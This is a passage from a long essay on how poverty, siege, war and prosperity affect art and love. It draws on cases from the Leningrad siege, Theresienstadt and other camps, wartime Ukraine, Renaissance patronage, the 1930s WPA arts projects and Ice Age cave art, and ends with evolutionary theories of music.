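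This study and Jankowiak and Fischer's can both be right, because they measure different things. People may be able to fall in love nearly everywhere, but prosperity may change how often they act on love, how long it lasts, or how much they admire it. For example, a poor village might celebrate one elopement in a generation, while a rich town might expect every bride to be in love. If love helps couples stay together and raise children, as some theorists argue, poverty is unlikely to eliminate it.

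But literature could also change without any change in how ordinary people loved. In most of these periods few people could read, and authors often wrote for courts, nobles or rich townspeople. When a region grew richer, it could support more people with the leisure to read romances. Copying books was also expensive, so a poor monastery would copy scripture and chronicles first. The love songs villagers sang would go unrecorded, and poor periods would look less romantic than they were.

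The plough does not remove this problem, because bigger harvests also paid for courts, towns and scribes. The fact that the same trend appears from Europe to Japan does not help much either, since prosperity could have created a leisured audience in all of those places. Baumard's team did find that, where records exist, love stories became more important in periods when people also had warmer attitudes towards children. That suggests a wider change in feeling, although those records also come mostly from people who could write. Songs and folk tales collected from peasants in richer and poorer districts would be a better test. Jankowiak and Fischer's survey already shows that people without written literature sang about love.

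## Art in sieges, camps and wars

Peasants' songs are evidence that art survives long poverty, but starvation is different. The best-documented art by starving people comes from the Second World War, when the German army besieged Leningrad and the SS imprisoned musicians from most of Europe. Some musicians ate much better than the people around them, so it matters who fed them and why.

### Leningrad's radio orchestra

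German troops cut Leningrad's last railway link on 8 September 1941, with more than 2.5 million people still in the city. The New York Review of Books (2018) puts civilian deaths at about 800,000, most from starvation. At the worst point, workers got 250 grams of bread a day, and office staff and dependants got 125, according to *Fireman Shostakovich* in the London Review of Books.

The opera companies, the conservatory and the Philharmonic had already left for the east, so the only symphony orchestra still in the city was the radio's. The historian Julia Kantor (2023) has used city archives to trace what happened to it. Its last concert of the year was on 14 December and its last rehearsal on the 29th. BBC News' *Shostakovich's symphony played by a starving orchestra* quotes a line from the orchestra's log: "Rehearsal did not take place. Srabian is dead. Petrov is sick."

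The radio stopped broadcasting music that winter. A city Party secretary later recalled advising against music while people were starving. The poet Olga Berggolts, who worked at the station, found its absence depressing. On 6 February, the Radio Committee told the city's leaders that seven players had died, 16 were ill and severely emaciated, and 12 were too weak to work. By the end of March, 27 were dead and only 16 could work. Michigan Public (2014) reports a much higher loss of about 70 players, perhaps because it includes those who were alive but could not come back.

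The authorities then decided to rebuild the orchestra, and Kantor's documents show that they treated this as a political matter. They guaranteed the players a Category I ration, the best a civilian could officially get, and opened a clinic in the Astoria hotel for the weakest. Radio broadcasts called for every musician in the city to come forward. Galina Lelyukhina, a flautist of about 20 who had scurvy and worked in a factory, took her flute and went. The conductor, Karl Eliasberg, told her not to go back to the factory. He was so weak that people pulled him to rehearsals on a child's sledge.

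About 40 people came to the first rehearsal, on 30 March, and Eliasberg sent them home after 40 minutes. (BBC News says only 15 came, but it may have counted only the orchestra's old members.) He kept those who could still play and were not hopelessly emaciated, because he had no time to wait for long recoveries. On 5 April they managed half a concert, for which tickets had sold out in two days.

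Shostakovich had dedicated his Seventh Symphony to Leningrad, but it needs a very large orchestra. A special plane brought the score in July, according to the Presidential Library's *Symphony No. 7*, and the army lent players from its bands. Some musicians died during the months of rehearsal, and Eliasberg had to replace them at once. On 9 August the hall could not hold everyone who came, and some women wore their best dresses, now far too big for them. Soviet artillery bombarded the German guns to keep them silent during the performance.

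The August concert is weaker evidence than it looks that starving people make music. The players had been on better rations for four months, the worst of the famine was over, and the soldiers among them had received army rations all winter. The orchestra collapsed in December and January, when its players had only the same rations as other civilians. Its recovery shows that a winter of starvation had not destroyed their skill. It is harder to tell how much they still wanted to play, since the Category I ration was itself a good reason to do so.

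The audience is better evidence that people wanted music, because nobody fed them for attending. Bread was rationed and money bought little food, so buying a ticket probably didn't deprive anyone of a meal. But people with little strength to spare had to walk across the city to attend, and those too weak to walk did not come.

### What people read during the siege

The historian Alexis Peri drew on diaries that Leningraders kept during the siege for *Minds Under Siege* and her later book, *The War Within* (2017), which uses 125 of them. Many describe a loss of feeling like the Minnesota volunteers' withdrawal, but more severe. One woman who searched frozen flats for surviving children found people lying in bed beside dead relatives, too apathetic to react, let alone read a novel or listen to one. According to The Spectator's *Whisper who dares* (2016), diarists recognised this apathy as a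 sign that death was near.

Others read eagerly. *You are with me for life pip* (Anecdotal Evidence, 2018) quotes the critic Lydia Ginzburg, who thought that people read *War and Peace* to measure their own conduct against it. Some of Peri's diarists were just puzzled by the book, since Tolstoy's Rostovs are not starving and leave Moscow with cartloads of belongings. In another diary, Tusia reads Dickens in a bomb shelter. This angers her friend Shura, who thinks that people should concentrate and wait for death instead of distracting themselves. The two women were equally hungry and in the same danger, so hunger alone cannot explain why one of them wanted a novel.

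In *Wartime suffering and survival* (2021), the sociologist Jeffrey Hass argues that attachments to particular people and things, which he calls anchors, helped hold Leningraders together. In a later reply to critics, *Making Sense of Suffering, Soviet Politics, and the Human Condition*, he says that official ideology mattered less to Leningraders than survival. When they cared about something larger, it was often the city or Soviet civilisation. That may be why a symphony dedicated to Leningrad could move people who had little interest in what the Party wanted them to feel.

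The siege also produced poems that no official would have paid for. Gennady Gor, a science fiction writer, wrote savage verses in which a man eats a laughing girl named Rebecca. People who had known him were astonished when the poems were discovered after his death. Scarcity should stop orchestras long before it stops poetry, because a symphony needs dozens of people strong enough to play on the same day, while a poet needs only paper and some strength. This seems to have happened in Leningrad.

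### Verdi in Theresienstadt

In November 1941 the SS began turning Theresienstadt (Terezín in Czech), a garrison town north of Prague, into a ghetto for Jews. It sent about 140,000 people there. Some 33,000 died in the ghetto, and the SS sent about 88,000 on to Auschwitz and other places, where it murdered most of them. The prisoners' own administration had too little food to distribute. It gave more to children and heavy labourers and less to the old, who died in the greatest numbers. It also ran a leisure department, which released some musicians from other labour.

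Prisoners had started making music before the SS encouraged it. The conductor Rafael Schächter gathered a volunteer choir of 150 and taught them Verdi's *Requiem* by heart, because he had the only score. They performed it 16 times between September 1943 and June 1944, according to Jewish Journal's *Defiant Requiem*. His singers kept being deported. The last, smaller choir gave 15 of those performances, according to World ORT's *Raphael Schächter*.

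According to Centro Primo Levi's *Why the new “Holocaust Music” is an insult to music*, the SS permitted all this for propaganda and to distract the prisoners from their coming deportation. Before a Red Cross inspection of the ghetto, the SS had the streets smartened up and deported about 7,500 people so that the town would look less crowded. The Defiant Requiem Foundation's *More About Theresienstadt, Rafael Schächter, and the Requiem* dates the last *Requiem* to the day of the visit, 23 June 1944, with SS officers and the Red Cross delegates in the audience.

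The composer Viktor Ullmann also wrote an opera in the ghetto, *Der Kaiser von Atlantis*, to a libretto by another prisoner, Peter Kien. SS officials stopped the rehearsals in 1944. That October, with the inspection over and a propaganda film shot, the SS deported most of the leading musicians to Auschwitz. The transport of 16 October carried Schächter, Ullmann and the composers Pavel Haas and Gideon Klein, none of whom survived the war.

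Theresienstadt is stronger evidence than Leningrad that people make music for its own sake under extreme want. Most of the choir were amateurs who rehearsed after a day's work, and singing did not save them from deportation. But they could continue only while the SS wanted to show the ghetto to visitors. Forbidden Music's *Music In The Camps* (2025) calls Theresienstadt an exception and argues that this propaganda role left more room for serious composition there than in other camps. Much of the music that survives from elsewhere is light, such as hit songs and operetta tunes arranged for whatever instruments were at hand.

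### Who heard music in the other camps

Most concentration camps had a prisoner orchestra that played on SS orders. Its main job was to keep work gangs in step as they marched out and back, so guards could count them. *I’ll Take You in the Orchestra Right Now* (Petit, 2024) describes how orchestras also accompanied punishments and executions. At Mauthausen in July 1942, the camp authorities paraded a recaptured prisoner, Hans Bonarewitz, to a love song whose German title means "Come Back", and hanged him the next day.

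Prisoners organised their own concerts in the evenings and on Sundays. Many required an invitation, and some charged admission in camp money. Petit finds that the audience consisted mostly of privileged prisoners, a group that usually excluded Jews, and that the great majority of prisoners had no energy for entertainment because they were struggling to stay alive. Musicians who went from block to block often earned bread or cigarettes.

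The men's orchestra at Birkenau, part of the Auschwitz complex, comes close to an experiment in what musicians need to keep playing. At first nearly all its members did the same hard labour as other prisoners and rehearsed at night. Some collapsed and others threw themselves on the electric fence, and the orchestra "shrank catastrophically", in the words of its violinist Szymon Laks. Later some members worked indoors, copying parts and mending instruments, and from 1944 they received regular bonuses. In the women's orchestra, the conductor Alma Rosé was not convinced by Violette Jacquet-Silberstein's playing, but took her on after finding her in tears with bare, muddy feet. Jacquet-Silberstein believed that this saved her life.

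Shirli Gilbert's *Music in the Holocaust* (2005) is a historical study of music in the Warsaw and Vilna ghettos and the camps at Sachsenhausen and Auschwitz. Survivors and museums had long called this music "spiritual resistance". Gilbert thought the phrase was well meant, since it restores some dignity to people whom others had portrayed as passive, but she argued that it tends towards sentimentality and myth. It suggests that prisoners in general had music and drew strength from it, when access depended heavily on rank, nationality and money. In the Warsaw ghetto, smugglers could listen to a pianist in a café while beggars sang for bread in the street outside.

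But many prisoners did describe their music as resistance. Edgar Krasa, who sang bass in the *Requiem*, said that Schächter gave the singers "some element of control over their circumstances", according to Accidental Talmudist. He also told the conductor Murry Sidlin that the text was a code, with the singers addressing its threats of judgement on the wicked to the SS. Wlodarski (2022) accepts in *Musical Testimonies of Terezín and the Possibilities of Contrapuntal Listening* that many witnesses confirm this kind of account. But she has found that well-meaning interviewers often encouraged uplifting stories and failed to hear darker ones.

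Some of the evidence is too early for that objection. In 1933, after a night of extreme violence at the Börgermoor camp, the communist prisoner Wolfgang Langhoff got permission to stage a circus, which ended with a new song about the "peat bog soldiers". He wrote in 1935 that for a few hours the prisoners had dared to act "without orders, without instructions". The guards also liked the song, which its composer called a conscious song of protest, as Gilbert herself notes in *Songs from the Holocaust*.

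Other musicians rejected the idea. Laks secretly arranged three polonaises at Birkenau and was surprised when Polish friends congratulated him on an act of resistance. For him, arranging them was an "ordinary musical satisfaction", and he did not see how it could harm the Germans. His testimony is perhaps the best single piece of evidence that people go on wanting music for itself, because he turned down a more flattering explanation.

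Gilbert and her critics are largely answering different questions. Krasa knew what singing meant to him and his friends, while Gilbert asked how many prisoners had a similar experience. Her answer seems right for concerts but less clearly right for songs, which need no instruments or invitations. Her own essay describes ordinary people making up songs in streets, soup kitchens and barracks. In the Łódź ghetto, the poet Yeshayahu Shpigl, grieving for his daughter, took a Yiddish lullaby in which a child is promised raisins and almonds and rewrote it so that the child would get neither. At Ravensbrück, the music teacher Ludmila Peškařová composed songs in her head during hours-long roll calls.

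Art that needed few resources could still be dangerous. Two Jewish prisoners at Ravensbrück, Käthe Leichter and Herta Breuer, wrote a play that their block performed in secret in 1940. After someone informed on them, the SS locked several women in the punishment cells for six weeks and stopped the whole block's bread for four weeks. In 1944, the French resistance fighter Germaine Tillion wrote an operetta mocking the camp. Other prisoners had no food to give her, but they took the risk of hiding her in a crate for several days so that she could work on it.

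### Ukraine since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put artists in danger but did not starve most of the country. Mariupol, where people ran out of food and water under siege that March, was an exception. Ukraine is therefore a better test of Hobbes's claim that fear destroys the arts than of Malthus's claims about scarcity.

Ukrainian audiences came back quickly. *The Witch of Konotop*, which opened at the Ivan Franko theatre in Kyiv in 2023, sold out for months. In Kharkiv, about 30 kilometres from the Russian border, the opera company began performing underground in 2024. Surveys for the Ukrainian Book Institute found that the share of adults who read a book every day roughly doubled between 2020 and 2023. A very large bookshop, Sens, opened on Kyiv's main street in 2024.

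Ukraine's wartime book boom may have causes other than a greater love of books. Ukraine banned imports of Russian books, which had competed with local ones, and many people switched to reading in Ukrainian. Most men of military age could not travel abroad, so they had fewer other ways to spend their free time. The state has also paid for some of the purchases, for example by giving 18-year-olds money for books.

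Ukraine fits Hobbes's view that the arts depend on a state that keeps people safe, since its government has protected most of its cities well enough to keep them working. Artists fared worst where that protection failed. In occupied Kherson in 2022, Russian soldiers shot the conductor Yuriy Kerpatenko in his home after he refused to take part in a concert for the occupiers, according to Ukraine's culture ministry. In May 2024 a missile hit one of the country's largest book printers, in Kharkiv, killing seven people and burning about 50,000 books. By 2025 the writers' association PEN Ukraine had counted more than a hundred writers, artists and other cultural workers killed in the war, many of them as soldiers.

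### Art that survives and art that is lost

Evenings when nobody could play usually leave no trace, unlike concerts, which leave posters, programmes and proud memories. The entry about Srabian and Petrov is unusual because someone still had the strength to record that the music had stopped. Anyone who judges a siege or a camp by its surviving works will therefore overestimate how many people had art in their lives.

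Extra food for musicians makes the bias in survivors' memoirs worse. Suppose that ten prisoners in a hundred play in a camp orchestra, and that half of them survive because they get lighter work and more bread. If only a tenth of the other 90 survive, five of the 14 survivors will be orchestra members. More than a third of the memoirs would then come from people who had played, though they were only a tenth of the prisoners.

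The preferences of scholars and governments also shape the record. Milewski (2007) observed in *Music in the Holocaust* that research had concentrated on Theresienstadt, the ghetto the Nazis had set up for display. Soviet editors wanted heroic stories from Leningrad and disliked too much talk of food, and some diarists cut their manuscripts to suit the editors. Shostakovich complained that people had "covered with syrup" the story of his music, according to The American Scholar's *The Worst of Times*.

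Much art has also been lost, so the record is incomplete as well as too flattering. Hundreds of camp songs survive largely because Aleksander Kulisiewicz, a singer imprisoned at Sachsenhausen, spent years after the war collecting them. In March 2022, the Ukrainian children's writer Volodymyr Vakulenko buried his diary under a cherry tree shortly before Russian soldiers took him away and killed him. The novelist Victoria Amelina dug it up that September, after Ukrainian troops had retaken his village, and was killed by a Russian missile the following summer.

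## Art in long depressions and in prosperous times

Sieges and camps last for months or years, so they provide little evidence about art in a society that stays poor or rich for decades. Over such long periods, greater wealth may lead to more art, but the amount also depends on how much of the wealth belongs to people who buy art and on the price of an artist's time.

Suppose a town earns 100,000 florins a year. Its rich families receive 20% of that and spend 5% of their income on paintings. If a painting costs 10 florins, they buy 100. Then trade slumps and the town's income falls to 80,000 florins. If the rich now receive 30% of it, they buy 120 paintings, and if painters short of work also accept 8 florins, the rich buy 150. In general, *N* = *Y* × *c* × *f*/*p*, where *N* is the number of works, *Y* the town's income, *c* the patrons' share of it, *f* the fraction they spend on art, and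 *p* the price of a work. A slump lowers *Y*, but it can also increase *N* by raising *c* or *f* or lowering *p*.

### Why Renaissance merchants paid for art

In *Hard Times and Investment in Culture* (1953), the historian Robert Lopez argued that the Italian Renaissance grew out of a depression. Trade had shrunk since the early fourteenth century, so rich Italians had few good investments and put their money into culture. In the formula, *f* rises because the patron loses less profit by spending on art. A merchant who puts 1,000 florins into a chapel gives up 150 florins a year if the wool trade returns 15%, but only 50 if it returns 5%.

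Lopez said he "narrowly escaped lynching" by other historians for this, according to *Prosperity or Hard Times in Renaissance Italy?* (1989). By 1989, most historians outside economics had come to accept the depression, while a growing number of economic historians no longer did.

The economic historian Carlo Cipolla raised the main objection in the 1960s. The Black Death, which reached Italy in 1347 and kept returning, killed so many people that total trade could fall while the survivors grew richer. If a city loses 40% of its people and 30% of its output, output per person rises by about a sixth. Malanima (2018) used much better data in *Italy in the Renaissance* and found that this had happened in central and northern Italy. Incomes and living standards improved remarkably between 1348 and 1450, and he concluded that a favourable economy was probably a precondition for the Renaissance.

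That conclusion fits the early Renaissance better than the later one. Malanima also found that living standards fell from the mid-fifteenth century and eventually returned to their old level. Donatello and Masaccio worked in the prosperous decades, but Leonardo, Michelangelo and Raphael worked while ordinary Italians were getting poorer.

Richard Goldthwaite's *Wealth and the Demand for Art in Italy, 1300-1600* (1993) helps explain how art could flourish anyway. He argued that urban industry stayed important and that wealth per head among the upper classes kept rising into the seventeenth century. On his account, the later Renaissance depended on the wealth of patrons rather than on general prosperity.

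Goldthwaite also thought that patrons had better reasons to build than a lack of investment opportunities. In extracts reproduced in SUNY Oneonta's *Magnificence and Splendor*, he describes how humanist writers told rich Florentines that spending on fine buildings was a virtue that only the rich could have. The architect Leon Battista Alberti wrote that people put up great structures so "that our posterity may suppose us to have been great persons". A man who wants to be remembered may well build more when business is good. Filippo Strozzi began his enormous palace in Florence in 1489, after his fortune had grown severalfold over two decades. Lopez could still be right about other families, but showing it would require account books in which spending on building rose as profits fell.

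### Painting after the Black Death

The plague also killed artists. According to La Gazzetta Italiana's *Sculpture in Siena before the Plague*, Siena's population fell from about 50,000 before 1348 to about 14,000 afterwards. The dead probably included two of the city's best painters, the brothers Ambrogio and Pietro Lorenzetti.

In *Painting in Florence and Siena after the Black Death* (1951), the art historian Millard Meiss argued that the plague led Tuscan painters to turn from lifelike human scenes to an older, more severe religious style. Brown University's adapted extract, *Painting in Florence and Siena*, gives his reasons. Newly rich patrons had conservative tastes, the old merchant families felt guilty about how they had made their money, and nearly everyone took the plague as a punishment.

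Henk van Os replied in 1981 that changes in the population and in who commissioned paintings explained more than a spiritual crisis did. Other scholars doubted that style had changed much at mid-century. Luciano Bellosi undermined one of Meiss's most striking examples, the *Triumph of Death* fresco in Pisa, by arguing in 1974 that it dated from before the plague. Even so, Wilkins (2013) observed in *Reconsidering the Artistic Response to the Black Death in Italy* that Meiss's low opinion of these paintings left a lasting impression of a lull.

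This dispute can't settle whether wealth makes art better. The survivors were richer on average, but they had also lost many of their masters, and critics disagree about whether the later work is worse.

Quantity is easier to measure. *Paradoxes of Inequality in Renaissance Italy* (Cohn, 2021) uses 2,879 wills from 1276 to 1425, drawn from five Tuscan and Umbrian cities and the country around them, to count the art that people ordered for churches and other religious buildings. Artisans and peasants often appear among the patrons. A blacksmith in the hill town of Bibbiena wanted a panel of the Virgin with himself kneeling on one side and his dead father on the other, both labelled by name. A greengrocer in Arezzo left 4 lire for scenes of the Holy Ghost.

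These orders peaked in 1348, although Cohn had expected them to multiply as working people grew richer. He found only two artisans who ordered church art between 1401 and 1425. Orders from the elite rose sharply over the last 50 years of the period. The average cost of a commission was nine times what it had been a generation earlier, although basic goods had become cheaper. Rich families now ordered whole chapels, with tombs, silver chalices, frescoes and an income for the priests. Some made the church promise to keep other people's memorials away. In 1417 one Florentine had the friars of Santo Spirito agree that no banner or painting would block the view of his chapel from as far away as the organ.

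A working man could still afford a small picture. By the 1440s an ordinary mason could earn 175 to 200 lire a year, so a modest painting at the previous century's typical price of 10 lire would have taken about three weeks' pay. But he could no longer put one on a church wall. Cohn thinks elites felt threatened by the growing equality of incomes and used church art to set themselves apart. If so, neither total wealth nor its concentration explains this case very well, because fortunes were becoming more equal while spending on chapels soared. The rich had become willing to spend a larger share of their wealth, as Lopez supposed, but they did so for status.

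The wills record only 61 artisans and peasants who ordered art, and they omit most of what people bought while alive. Cohn notes that working people may have turned to ready-made pictures for their homes, cheap votive offerings, and altarpieces they paid for jointly through religious brotherhoods. In the seventeenth-century Dutch Republic, where painters sold mainly to private homes, general prosperity did lead people to buy a great deal of art. Bakers and carpenters owned paintings, some of which cost no more than a few days' wages, and historians estimate that Dutch painters produced millions of works.

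Economic growth can also change what art is about. *Economic Transformation and Cultural Change* (2026) found that in France between 1700 and 1789, an unexpected rise in national income led to more middle-class life in plays over the next four years, but had no clear effect on scenes of aristocratic life. The evidence is fairly weak because the study used 68% confidence intervals, which would show an effect about a third of the time even if there were none.

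### Artists on relief in the 1930s

The Los Angeles Times' *The worst of times can make for the best of arts* cites the United States in the 1930s, the usual example of good art in bad times. The Arts Fuse's *The Collective Stupidity* points out that American artists had often struggled during the boom as well. Frank Lloyd Wright had little work for most of the 1920s, then designed one of his greatest buildings, Fallingwater, in the middle of the Depression. But it was a weekend house for the owner of a Pittsburgh department store, so it mainly shows what a client who was still rich could commission.

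Most artists had no such client. Private buyers had cut back, and sound films had already put thousands of cinema musicians out of work. In 1933 the painter George Biddle wrote to President Roosevelt, an old schoolmate, suggesting that the government hire artists to paint murals, as Mexico had done. Two years later the Works Progress Administration, a large employment programme for people on relief, set up projects for art, music, theatre and writing. Its head, Harry Hopkins, defended paying artists by saying that "they've got to eat just like other people".

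At their peak in 1936, the four projects employed about 40,000 people, a little over 1% of the programme's workforce. The art project produced about 2,500 murals, 17,700 sculptures and 108,000 easel paintings before it closed. It paid New York painters around $24 a week, and hired Jackson Pollock, Mark Rothko and many other little-known artists. A separate Treasury scheme held competitions to decorate post offices and chose artists for quality rather than need.

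A contributor to *Our Country and Our Culture*, a 1952 symposium, remembered the projects as the first time the American government had helped painters, musicians, writers "and even actors". In terms of the formula, the country had become poorer and private patrons had withdrawn, but artists' time was cheap and unemployment gave the state a reason to buy it. Unlike Ireland's recent basic income for artists, the projects were emergency relief, and they lost their main justification as people found other work.

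The theatre project ended first, in June 1939, when Congress closed it after hearings in which critics accused it of spreading communism. About 8,000 people lost their jobs. The other projects continued with state sponsors until the war economy needed workers, and had closed by 1943. Officials sold some leftover canvases by the pound as scrap, and a New York dealer resold them for a few dollars each. Pollock worked as a caretaker at the museum that is now the Guggenheim until the collector Peggy Guggenheim offered him $150 a month. In Utah, a relief orchestra found local money and became the Utah Symphony. Some of the art therefore continued after federal pay ended, but only where another patron took over.

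It is hard to know how much of this art people would have made without the projects. Some painters would have kept working at night for no pay, but a mural or a play with a full cast needs funding, so the projects probably added more of those than of easel paintings.

### Composers in wartime

War, like a depression, can close opera houses, make publishers cautious and drive away patrons. Borowiecki and O’Hagan (2013), in *Impact of war on individual life-cycle creativity*, compared the yearly output of 115 prominent composers born after 1800 with the dates of wars, and found that wars reduced their output overall.

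The average combines wars with very different effects. Borowiecki and Law (2026), in *Music Under Pressure*, separated defensive wars, in which an enemy invades or directly threatens the composer's country, from others. At most ages, composers in defensive wars produced more major works than composers in peacetime. Civil wars did the most damage, since they split audiences and institutions that a foreign threat might have united. Borowiecki and Law suggest that composers whose country is under attack feel their work matters more, because the public wants music about what it is going through.

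The increase may be partly an illusion. The study counts only works that a 1978 reference book listed as important, and Borowiecki and Law themselves argue that war makes some pieces famous by linking them with national survival. A symphony written during an invasion may therefore be more likely to be listed than an equally good one written in peacetime. Composers who lived through invasions may also have been more productive to begin with.

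War displaced composers. Béla Bartók left Hungary for the United States in 1940 and struggled to make a living there. Erich Korngold left Austria and became a leading composer of film music in Hollywood. Part of the music had moved to New York and Los Angeles, where there was more money, so it would look like a collapse if judged only by Vienna or Budapest.

Shortage also changes what composers write. The First World War stranded Igor Stravinsky in Switzerland, cut off from his usual patrons. His *Rite of Spring* (1913) had needed an orchestra of about a hundred, but in 1918 he wrote *The Soldier's Tale* for seven players, partly so that a small company could afford to tour it. The figures on output cover only the most successful composers, who were the most likely to keep some income, and leave out the orchestral players who lost their jobs.

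### The coldest millennia of the Ice Age

The people of Ice Age Europe provide a much longer test. They had no money and, as far as anyone knows, no rich patrons. Between about 26,000 and 19,000 years ago, ice covered Scandinavia and much of Britain. People abandoned most of northern Europe and survived in refuges farther south, especially in south-west France and Iberia.

People went on making art during the coldest part of the last ice age. Radiocarbon dates put many of the animal drawings in Cosquer cave, near Marseille, at around 22,000 years ago. At Parpalló, a cave near Valencia, archaeologists have found more than 5,000 engraved or painted stone slabs, many from the coldest millennia. Recent dates from antler found at Lascaux suggest that people were using that cave about 21,000 years ago. But most of the drawings at Chauvet are much older than that period, and far more carved bone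 and antler survives from the five thousand years after it.

More art in those later millennia need not mean that each person made more, because the population may have grown too. In *Human population dynamics in Europe over the Last Glacial Maximum* (2015), Miikka Tallavaara and colleagues used climate models to estimate that Europe's population fell from 330,000 to 130,000 between 30,000 and 23,000 years ago, then grew to 410,000 by 13,000 years ago. In 2005, Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel and colleagues used archaeological sites to estimate that the population stayed below 6,000 until after the coldest period, with no fall. These estimates are too far apart for anyone to calculate how much art there was per person.

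The surviving objects are also too few to show how much effort people put into art. People used Parpalló for more than 10,000 years, so its slabs average less than one every two years, few enough that one person in each generation could have made them all.

Archaeologists have nevertheless proposed reasons why hardship might have encouraged art. Michael Jochim argued in 1983 that people crowded into the refuges, where they lived partly on salmon, and needed ceremonies in painted caves to settle disputes and mark their territory. Clive Gamble argued in 1982 that scattered groups needed distant allies to turn to in bad years, and that a shared style helped strangers recognise each other. His main example was the small female figures that people from France to Russia carved, mostly as the climate was worsening. Both explanations could be true of different kinds of art, since crowding would explain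 why painted caves cluster in the refuges, and alliances would explain why similar figures turn up thousands of kilometres apart.

The clusters may instead show where art survives. Limestone caves protect paintings, while rain and frost destroy them on open rock, and any art on wood or hide has rotted. In the 1990s archaeologists recognised thousands of engravings in Portugal's Côa valley, showing that people also made a great deal of art outdoors. Dates are also uncertain, because radiocarbon works on charcoal but not on red ochre or engraved lines, so experts often have to judge a picture's age from its style.

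Art at least did not need a wealthy society or a rich buyer, though it did need time. One of the oldest known carvings, a lion-headed figure of mammoth ivory from southern Germany, is about 40,000 years old, and a craftsman who copied it with stone tools took roughly 400 hours. People in that cold climate weren't necessarily hungry, because the grasslands fed large herds of reindeer and horses, and meat kept well in the frost. A hunter with plenty of stored food may have had long winter evenings free for carving.

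## What art and love do for those who have them

A carver who spent 400 hours on an ivory figure could have spent them hunting or mending clothes. Many biologists and psychologists still think art and love can help people in the competition for food and offspring, because people who sang and fell in love may have left more descendants than people who did neither.

Why an activity arose, whether it is useful now and whether it is worth doing are separate questions, and their answers can differ. Parents may sing to babies because ancestors who sang raised more children, but that would not show that singing helps parents today or that it is worth doing. Feathers kept the ancestors of birds warm before they helped any bird to fly. Stroking a dog calms people, but Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues (2021) point out in *Origins of music in credible signaling* that stroking animals did not evolve for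 that purpose. Competition keeps or removes an activity according to its present use, so its origin is only a clue to whether it will last.

### Why people make music

Most of the research on art concerns music. Charles Darwin was puzzled that people everywhere make music, although he did not think it "of the least use to man" in daily life. He guessed that early humans sang to charm the opposite sex, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller revived the idea in 2000. Playing well takes a healthy brain and body and a lot of spare time, all of which are hard for a possible partner to check. Music would then be a *costly signal*, a display that others believe because only those with the quality it shows can produce it.

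Mehr and colleagues argue that musical ability does not reliably appear around puberty, differ between the sexes or win partners, as it should if music evolved only to attract mates. Small children sing, women hear music about as well as men, and people also sing at work and at funerals. In a study of more than 10,000 Swedish twins, the more musical ones had slightly less mating success, according to *How music-induced emotions affect sexual attraction*, a 2024 review. Another paper, *How being perceived to be an artist boosts feelings of attraction*, cautions that the twin researchers had to rely on measures designed for other purposes.

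Newer experiments give more support to Darwin's hypothesis that music evolved through sexual selection. *Darwin's sexual selection hypothesis revisited* (2022) found that musicality increases sexual attraction in both sexes. This is good evidence that music can help people attract partners now, but not that it evolved for that purpose, since an expensive car may attract partners too. The twin study is closer to what selection acts on, because it looked at people's sexual and reproductive histories rather than their ratings of strangers. But its subjects were Swedes with access to contraception, so their histories are a poor guide to reproduction in the Ice Age.

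Mehr and colleagues agree that music is a signal that is hard to fake, but they think it advertises other things, including the strength of an alliance. A group can only drum and dance in tight time if its members have practised together, so a good performance shows rivals and possible allies that the group can cooperate. There is similar evidence from magpie-larks, Australian birds that sing duets. Pairs that have been together longer coordinate better, and resident males sang back more to recordings of well-coordinated duets than to poorly coordinated ones. The evidence from people is weaker. Listeners thought musicians formed a better coalition when the instruments were in time than when they were consistently out of time, but not when the comparison was with a scrambled recording.

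Music may also signal a parent's attention. Babies need that attention but cannot easily tell when they have it. A mother may look at her baby while thinking about something else, or hold it while asleep. When she sings, she can't be talking to another adult, and she can change the song as the baby fusses or settles. Human babies also have more rivals for attention than young chimpanzees do, because mothers in foraging societies have children about twice as often as chimpanzees do.

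Mehr and colleagues tested this theory by studying two rare genetic disorders. Babies with Angelman syndrome feed voraciously and demand a lot of their mothers, while babies with Prader-Willi syndrome demand unusually little. As the theory predicts, people with Angelman syndrome relax less than others when they hear music, and people with Prader-Willi syndrome relax more. But both disorders affect the brain in many other ways, so the difference may have little to do with music in particular.

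Savage, Loui and colleagues (2021) argue in *Music as a coevolved system for social bonding* that music creates attachments rather than advertising them. A steady beat and repeated patterns let people predict what others will do next. Predicting correctly together is pleasant and creates goodwill that outlasts the song. They suggest that people first invented music, and that those who responded to it most strongly then did better, much as dairy farming favoured people who could digest milk as adults.

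Experiments generally find that people cooperate more after making music or dancing together. Mehr and colleagues reply that many participants may have guessed what result the researchers wanted. They also raise the problem of free-riding. Someone unmoved by music could benefit from the other singers' generosity without returning it, and would leave more descendants than they would. And if a group only needs to coordinate, talking takes less effort, which is why a rowing crew's coxswain shouts instead of singing.

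In a commentary published with Savage and colleagues' paper, Tudor Popescu, Nathan Oesch and Bryony Buck doubt that the two theories are rivals. A group has to be close before it can advertise its closeness, and music may have helped make it close. In another commentary, Fritz (2021) argues that the bonding theory is so broad that it will be hard to test.

The remaining view is that music has no evolved function. Pinker (1997), in *How the Mind Works*, called it "auditory cheesecake", meaning that it gives pleasure by stimulating abilities people have for other reasons, such as understanding speech. Mehr and colleagues disagree, pointing out that newborns respond to rhythm and melody, that some people are specifically tone-deaf, and that flutes go back at least 40,000 years. They admit that none of these facts is decisive alone, and that much of what composers have done since is cheesecake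 in Pinker's sense.

The Northern Aché of Paraguay complicate all of these theories except Pinker's. The anthropologist Kim Hill spent more than ten years in total among them between 1977 and 2020, and neither he nor other researchers saw any dancing or any singing to babies. According to UC Davis' *Study suggests dance and lullabies aren't universal human behaviors*, Aché adults sang alone, the men mostly about hunting and the women mostly about dead relatives. Parents calmed their babies with funny faces and playful talk. The Aché probably once had dances and lullabies and lost them, along with the ability to make fire, when their population collapsed, though the dances and lullabies may have been lost later, on reservations.

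Hill's co-author Manvir Singh says the case doesn't rule out evolved adaptations for dancing or for responding to lullabies. But it suggests that parents can do without lullabies, since other ways of soothing a baby work well enough. If music helps only a little more than its substitutes, natural selection will do little to restore it once a people has forgotten it.

Group music is missing or rare elsewhere too, and Patel and von Rueden (2021) argue that both the bonding and the alliance theories are incomplete until someone explains why. *Why Collective Music-Making is Sometimes Rare* compares the Aché with three other peoples, the Tsimane, the Ayoreo and the Tuvans. The most important factor was how much people did together on a large scale, especially in religion. All four peoples made music in groups at important social events, at least in the past. That fits the idea that group music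 is useful for holding a large group together or showing it off, and that people give it up when they have no such group.

### Love as a commitment

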